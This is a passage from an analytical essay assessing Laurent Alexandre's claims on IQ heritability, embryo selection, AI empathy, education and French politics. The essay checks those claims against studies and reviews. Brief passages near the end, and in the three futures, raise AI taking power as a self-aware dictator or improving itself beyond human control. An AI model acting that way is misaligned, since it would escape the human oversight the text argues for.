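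If the correlation for height is 0.95 in identical twins and 0.55 in fraternal twins, its heritability is twice the difference, or 80 percent. The heritability of cognitive ability is roughly 50 percent in twin studies, but it rises with age. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) cites estimates of 41 percent at age 9 and 66 percent at 17. "More than half" is therefore a fair summary for older teenagers, but not for children in primary school.

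Heritability still describes differences between people. In *L'héritabilité*, the geneticist De Vienne gives the example of ears. Genes determine how many ears a mammal has, but the heritability of that number is zero because the rare differences come from accidents. Heritability also depends on the environment. If France made its schools more equal, fewer of the differences between pupils would come from schooling, so the heritability of their results would rise. High heritability can therefore be a sign that schools treat children alike.

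High heritability also doesn't mean that a trait is hard to change. Turkheimer, in *Behavior Genetic Revanchism*, calls this a "classic mistake" and gives the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability. A special diet from birth largely prevents the damage without altering any genes. Sauce and Matzel (2018), in *The Paradox of Intelligence*, argue that intelligence can be both highly heritable and malleable because standard methods attribute the joint effects of genes and environments to genes alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tall, athletic children who get more basketball coaching and so improve more. A twin study counts the effect of that coaching as genetic. Similarly, if children who find reading easy get more books, some of Alexandre's 64 percent may be the effect of books, and Bourdieu could be partly right even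 if the figure is correct.

Alexandre could reasonably reply that nobody has found a diet that removes ordinary differences in IQ. In a rough calculation that assumes 50 percent heritability and ignores the interplay between genes and environments, giving everybody the same environment would halve the variance of IQ. The standard deviation would fall from 15 to 10.6, so most of the spread would remain. But giving everybody equally favourable genes would also leave a standard deviation of 10.6, so genetic enhancement could not equalise intelligence by itself either.

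### What neuro-enhancement could deliver (step 6)

Alexandre wants to break what he calls neurogenetic determinism by 2050. He expects neuro-enhancement to replace taxation as the way to reduce inequality, and the right to a high IQ to become as obvious as equality between men and women. According to Agence Europe, he writes that levelling cognitive inequalities should be "the obsession of the State". The reviewer thought he preferred embryo selection to brain implants for the time being.

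Embryo selection starts with a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) could choose the embryo with the highest score for IQ. The average gain would be about 2.5 IQ points, according to *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (2021). That is 0.17 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.13 from small classes that Alexandre dismissed. A genetic gain might last longer, but Alexandre himself estimates that ChatGPT gained more than 2.5 IQ points every month.

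Better scores would increase the gain only slowly, because it grows with the square root of the share of differences that a score explains. The 2025 study raised that share from 9 to 12 percent for general cognitive ability at age 25, which would increase the gain by about 15 percent. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* also cautions that scores may predict less well among siblings, the only group parents can choose from, than in the general population, and that selecting for one trait can change another.

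Gene editing might do more in theory. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* (2019) makes a case for using it to give a strong genetic predisposition to high intelligence to people who would otherwise have a weak one. But so many variants affect intelligence that doctors might have to make thousands of edits to each embryo.

Brain implants are even further from what Alexandre has in mind. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and the paralysed patient used it to move a computer cursor by thought. Other implants reduce tremors or turn attempted speech into words. These implants all restore lost abilities, and none has raised a healthy person's general intelligence.

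To show that the public is ready, Alexandre cites a survey in the journal *Science*. He writes in Revue Politique that 38 percent of Americans want to raise their babies' IQ with biotechnology, and he said in the talk that America had swung massively towards eugenics since ChatGPT came out. Meyer and colleagues ran the survey in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and asked about college attendance, not IQ. They asked people to imagine that they were already using IVF and that embryo screening was free and safe, and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 percent. Thirty-eight percent said they were more than 50 percent likely to use it, and 68 percent said the same about a course for the college admission test.

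One result of the survey does support Alexandre's expectation that competition will spread enhancement. People were more willing to use screening when told that nine in ten prospective parents used it than when told that one in ten did, but only by 5 percentage points. People with a university degree were also more willing than others, which counts against his hope for equality. Alexandre answers that the state should make enhancement available to everybody, and he asks whether French elites have the moral right to deny it to families of modest means. But if everybody gained 2.5 IQ points, the gaps between them would stay the same. To narrow those gaps, the state would have to give more enhancement to those with the lowest prospects and persuade everyone else to accept less.

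### Universal income and three futures

Alexandre rejects the main alternative, a universal income for people who can no longer compete with AI. He attributes this plan to Altman and calls it a nightmare that would keep people on benefits from leaving school until entering a nursing home. He argues for universal brain development instead.

The two policies are compatible, and Alexandre's timetable suggests that people might need both. He expected a social crisis as soon as GPT-5 spread, but he doesn't expect schools to start enhancing brains until about 2040. A child born that year from a selected embryo would not start work until around 2060. If AI took people's jobs in the meantime, they would need something to live on.

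Alexandre doesn't seem confident that enhancement will lead to equality. Agence Europe reports three futures from the book. In one, voters frightened by economic change elect a party that promises to put everything back as it was, a "great conservative leap backwards". In another, rival countries and religious or ethnic groups use enhancement to dominate one another, and each forces the others to go further. The third is a neuro-dictatorship run by technology companies, autocrats, a single party or, eventually, a self-aware AI.

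None of these is the "ultra-egalitarian society" that he says enhancement will make possible. The enhancement race also follows from his own third premise, because if rivalry prevents states from pausing AI, it will tempt them to enhance their most gifted citizens further instead of helping the others catch up.

He expressed a stronger doubt in June 2023. According to the proceedings published by the Patriots for Europe Foundation, he listed neuro-enhancement among the possible responses to AI and added that it is "not a viable solution" for the future of humanity. That is hard to reconcile with the book, and he argued for enhancement again in Revue Politique later that year. He may have been adapting to his audience, a party whose supporters include many opponents of transhumanism, or the editors may have altered his words. He may also think competition will force enhancement on people whether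 or not it is good for them. That would explain the gloomy futures, but not his claim that those who oppose enhancement are leading society towards revolution.

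## How the book was received and what Alexandre argued next

There is little documented criticism of the 2023 edition. The only easily found full review is Olivier Jehin's for Agence Europe, a news service that covers the European Union. A detailed rebuttal of Alexandre from the same year, by the Belgian professor Nicolas Neysen, responds to a talk, not the book. Sales figures are also hard to find, but publishers evidently saw demand. JC Lattès reprinted the 2017 edition in 2018, 2019 and 2020, and the new edition came out in paperback and in a Brazilian translation in 2024.

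### Jehin's review

Jehin recommends the book. He thinks it asks all the most fundamental questions about the future of our societies and answers some of them well. But Alexandre's personal beliefs run throughout, and some "border on obsession" and make him repeat himself. Jehin's main criticism is that Alexandre presents his reasoning as logical and neutral but often builds it on insufficient or unsuitable data. Picard had a similarly mixed impression of the 2017 edition. He found solid material on how human intelligence develops, but also very personal ideas about the future that rested on hypotheses.

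One of Jehin's examples is how Alexandre disputes the effects of climate change, though he doesn't say which data are inadequate. The other is Alexandre's claim that "the world has never been such a safe place", which Alexandre supports with estimates of deaths in two centuries of witch hunts, Aztec human sacrifices, and crime rates since the Middle Ages. Jehin replies that the Aztecs killed far fewer people than the genocides of the twentieth century alone.

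That reply is also weak, because the world had several times as many people in the twentieth century as in the Aztecs' time, and the number of deaths doesn't show each person's risk. Historians have also documented a long fall in European homicide rates, which supports Alexandre. But crime rates leave out wars and genocides, which killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, so his examples are too narrow to support a claim about the whole world.

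In the English version of the review, Jehin finds it strange that Alexandre credits ChatGPT with imitating the human "spirit", a religious idea, instead of human intelligence. This smaller objection may be a matter of translation, since the French word was presumably *esprit*, which also means "mind".

Jehin is most convincing on the role of the state. Alexandre calls it obsolete to think that the state should focus on justice and defence instead of cognitive inequalities. Jehin asks who would then be in charge of justice and defence. If robots were, a country would have to either buy them and depend on the seller, or invest heavily in research to build them. It would also have to command, maintain and modernise them. These are sovereign duties too, and Alexandre can hardly think defence secondary, given his warnings against giving up AI weapons.

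Jehin does accept the warning that Europe is far behind in new technologies, and he ends by urging it to catch up. Alexandre's evidence includes China's share of world research spending, which he says rose from 2 percent in 1995 to 23 percent, more than all of Europe's. He also argues that Europe lacks the huge databases that AI needs. This argument fits the AI of 2017 better than ChatGPT, because a language model learns largely from text on the public web, which a European company can collect too. A shortage of money and computing power is probably a greater handicap.

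The review also quotes a passage about truth, in which Alexandre thinks generative AI could create the equivalent of the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. He criticises Western governments for asking platforms to police themselves, which he compares to making Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google the world's editors-in-chief. He would rather have journalists authenticate reality, together with experts in neuro-ethics and regulators of brain implants. Schools would teach pupils to avoid addiction to the online world and protect their free will. Jehin doesn't object, but Alexandre's complaint about the platforms also applies to his own proposal, because whoever chose the journalists would have much of the power to define the truth that he doesn't want Google to have.

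### Neysen's answer to a talk

In November 2023 Alexandre spoke about generative AI at a corporate congress in Wavre, Belgium. Neysen, who teaches digital strategy at HEC Liège, wrote about the talk the following month in a La Libre Eco column, *Les hallucinations d'un transhumaniste*. He compared Alexandre's performance to stand-up comedy, admired the delivery and noted how much the audience laughed. He then picked out three claims that had astonished him.

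The first was that AI is more empathetic than humans. Alexandre argued that a hungry doctor pays less attention to patients, while an AI is never hungry or tired. In Paris in June, he had said that GPT-3 was twice as empathetic as doctors.

The evidence comes from an April 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by researchers at the University of California and elsewhere. They gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had already answered on a public Reddit forum. Health professionals then rated both sets of answers without knowing which were which. They judged 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, compared with only 5 percent of the doctors', so "twice as empathetic" understates the result on that measure.

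Neysen raises two objections, and points out that the researchers mentioned both but Alexandre mentioned neither. The first is that ChatGPT's answers were much longer, typically 168 to 245 words compared with 17 to 62 for the doctors'. Readers may take a detailed answer as a sign that somebody spent time on them. To separate warmth from length, researchers would have to compare answers of the same length. Alexandre could reply that length is part of the advantage, because ChatGPT can write 200 words to everybody, which a busy doctor has no time to do.

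Neysen's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that empathy towards patients has to be measured in a real consultation, because other studies have found that body language, especially eye contact, strongly affects how empathetic a doctor seems. He calls the study a laboratory experiment, which isn't quite right, since the questions came from real people, but those people didn't rate the answers. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT can write messages that health professionals find empathetic, but it provides little evidence about whether patients would feel better cared for.

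Alexandre also claimed that IT departments would absorb human resources. He argued that artificial brains would soon overtake human ones, so AI would make a company's strategic decisions and supervise the people carrying them out, making human management obsolete. Neysen calls it nonsense to treat AI and the biological brain as equivalent. He predicts instead that companies will need human managers more than ever to protect well-being at work, while AI will make IT systems more autonomous.

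Neither man offers much evidence here. Neysen's remark about brains doesn't settle the matter, because a company could hand decisions to an AI that works nothing like a brain, as long as the decisions were good. Alexandre's argument is also incomplete. Even if an AI made better decisions than managers, employees might not accept being hired, judged and dismissed by it, and a company would still need somebody to take responsibility.

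The third claim was that AI is green because it performs a task with less environmental impact than a person would. Neysen grants that this may be true of some individual tasks. He then cites figures from a professor at the University of Washington. Training a model like GPT-3 takes about 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, the annual use of more than 1,000 households, and answering the world's queries takes another gigawatt-hour a day.

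On these figures, ten days of use consume as much electricity as the training, and a year of use consumes about 36 times as much. Training therefore matters less than use, and Neysen's better argument is that the number of users is growing very fast. If each task needs half the energy but people give AI ten times as many tasks, consumption rises fivefold. To show that AI is green, Alexandre would have to show that it replaces work that pollutes more, instead of adding to it. This is also the part of Neysen's column most relevant to the book, since Jehin objects to how Alexandre argues about climate in it.

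### A talk to the Rassemblement National

Alexandre's most political audience that year was at a conference in Paris on 19 June 2023, where he debated with Rey. The foundation of Identity and Democracy, the European party to which the Rassemblement National (RN) then belonged, organised the event. The European Parliament partly funds the foundation, which holds such conferences to develop its political programme. Mathilde Androuët, an RN member of the European Parliament, opened the conference, and the RN's president, Jordan Bardella, closed it.

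According to the Patriots for Europe Foundation's proceedings, Alexandre told the foundation that the RN was the French party that thought most about AI. He had already written in *L'Express* in 2019 that Marine Le Pen was the party leader with the most advanced thinking on biotechnology and cognitive science. He said the left had turned against growth and feared that AI would prove it wrong, while President Macron's supporters avoided the subject for fear of a second Yellow Vest movement.

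His evidence for this was slight. He mentioned that Bardella had raised his hand when asked who used GPT-4 every day, but by his own estimate only about a quarter of the room used it at all. Androuët had also undercut his point about Macron in her introduction, when she said that the president's recent announcements on AI investment wouldn't change much but had at least revived the debate.

In the practical part of the talk, Alexandre said that France spent 2.2 percent of its national wealth on scientific research, compared with 3.1 percent in Germany and the United States and 4 to 5 percent in South Korea and Israel. He said that at least a fifth of the world's 50 best specialists in language models were French, but that a very good AI researcher in a French public institute earned less than 4,000 euros a month, while the leading French specialists earned at least a million a year. He wanted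 France to pay its scientists far better, and warned that it would otherwise be "the Zimbabwe of 2080". These proposals don't depend on his views about IQ or genes.

He also listed questions for a "patriotic party" to settle, such as whether the European Union protects France from China or holds it back, and whether France should move closer to Russia, which he considered very backward in AI. Speaking at the event, as Rey also did, doesn't make him a supporter of the party, but he went beyond explaining the technology. He praised his hosts and attacked their opponents, calling some on the left "green ayatollahs".

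The printed text is not a reliable transcript. It gives September 2023 as its date of legal deposit, yet a caption describes how OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November and then took him back. The foundation appears under its later name, and the opening page lists members of the European Parliament who were first elected in June 2024. The talk also seems to have changed. Alexandre refers to the release of ChatGPT "a year ago", but it was less than seven months old on the day of the conference. One passage also sets out the RN's position on transhumanism in what sounds like the party's own voice. This makes it more likely that an editor added the puzzling remark, set between dashes mid-sentence, that neuro-enhancement is "not a viable solution".

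### Telling students to stop studying

In 2025 Alexandre and the essayist Olivier Babeau published *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), with a subtitle about learning differently in the age of AI. Alexandre explained the argument to Nicolas de Pape of the Belgian news site 21News in *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe* ("Faced with AI, universities are sending our children to the slaughter"). He said that degree courses and the jobs they lead to no longer had anything to do with where technology was going. He recommended teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct several AIs together.

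In 2023 Alexandre argued that technical knowledge dates so quickly that children need a broad general education. He now uses the same premise to argue against long degrees. The two conclusions are compatible if people can get a general education outside university, as the subtitle suggests he means. But teaching oneself is easiest for people who already read well and have the discipline to keep going. Alexandre's own career, with its several degrees, does little to support the idea.

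His tone towards weaker students has also hardened. In 2023 he wanted the state to raise everybody's intelligence so that nobody would end up on a universal income. In the 21News interview he complained that universities had admitted young people who weren't clever or brave enough to be there, and said that today's world wasn't made for lazy people. He added that if he were 18, he would start a company at once. That may be good advice for a gifted and confident 18-year-old, but it offers little to the people his earlier book promised to help.

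A French National Assembly inquiry into AI in education and culture consulted Alexandre and Babeau in a round table with Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026, *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*). The inquiry also heard Rey and the engineer Luc Julia in separate sessions.

Chudeau and Calvez recommend adapting schools and universities instead of bypassing them. They want pupils to be able to use generative AI in class from the first year of secondary school, at about 11, and suggest considering supervised use in primary school. They would make AI training compulsory for all university students, and for teachers throughout their careers, with regular certification. They also propose an "AI satchel" of approved tools for every pupil and teacher. But they reject Estonia's approach of giving everybody a ChatGPT licence, because it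 is expensive and could take the place of teaching people how to use AI. Alexandre's 2023 proposal that every child spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4 was much closer to Estonia's approach.

### The 2027 election

Alexandre's next book as a co-author, *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election", 2026), is about the French election of 2027. In an interview about the book, *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA* (Colombain, 2026), he told the technology journalist Jérôme Colombain that AI's main weakness, making things up, was disappearing. He also said that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027, though elsewhere in the interview he said "almost all". Both versions are hard to reconcile with the IQ figures he gave in 2023, which already placed GPT-4 above almost everyone in France. He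 expects superintelligence to arrive during the next president's term, and he wants the state to dismiss every senior official who doesn't understand AI.

The most important change in Alexandre's argument since 2023 is about controlling AI. He said in the interview that AI could govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He described it as an intelligent species that might become far superior to humanity. He thinks people must consider limits, such as not letting AI improve itself without control or make decisions without human permission.

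Alexandre expected any pause to fail because countries are rivals, but that rivalry would threaten a ban on uncontrolled AI self-improvement just as much. If such a ban can hold, rivals can restrain themselves when the danger is great enough, and his case against a pause is weaker than he claimed. If it can't, France would gain little safety by adopting it alone.
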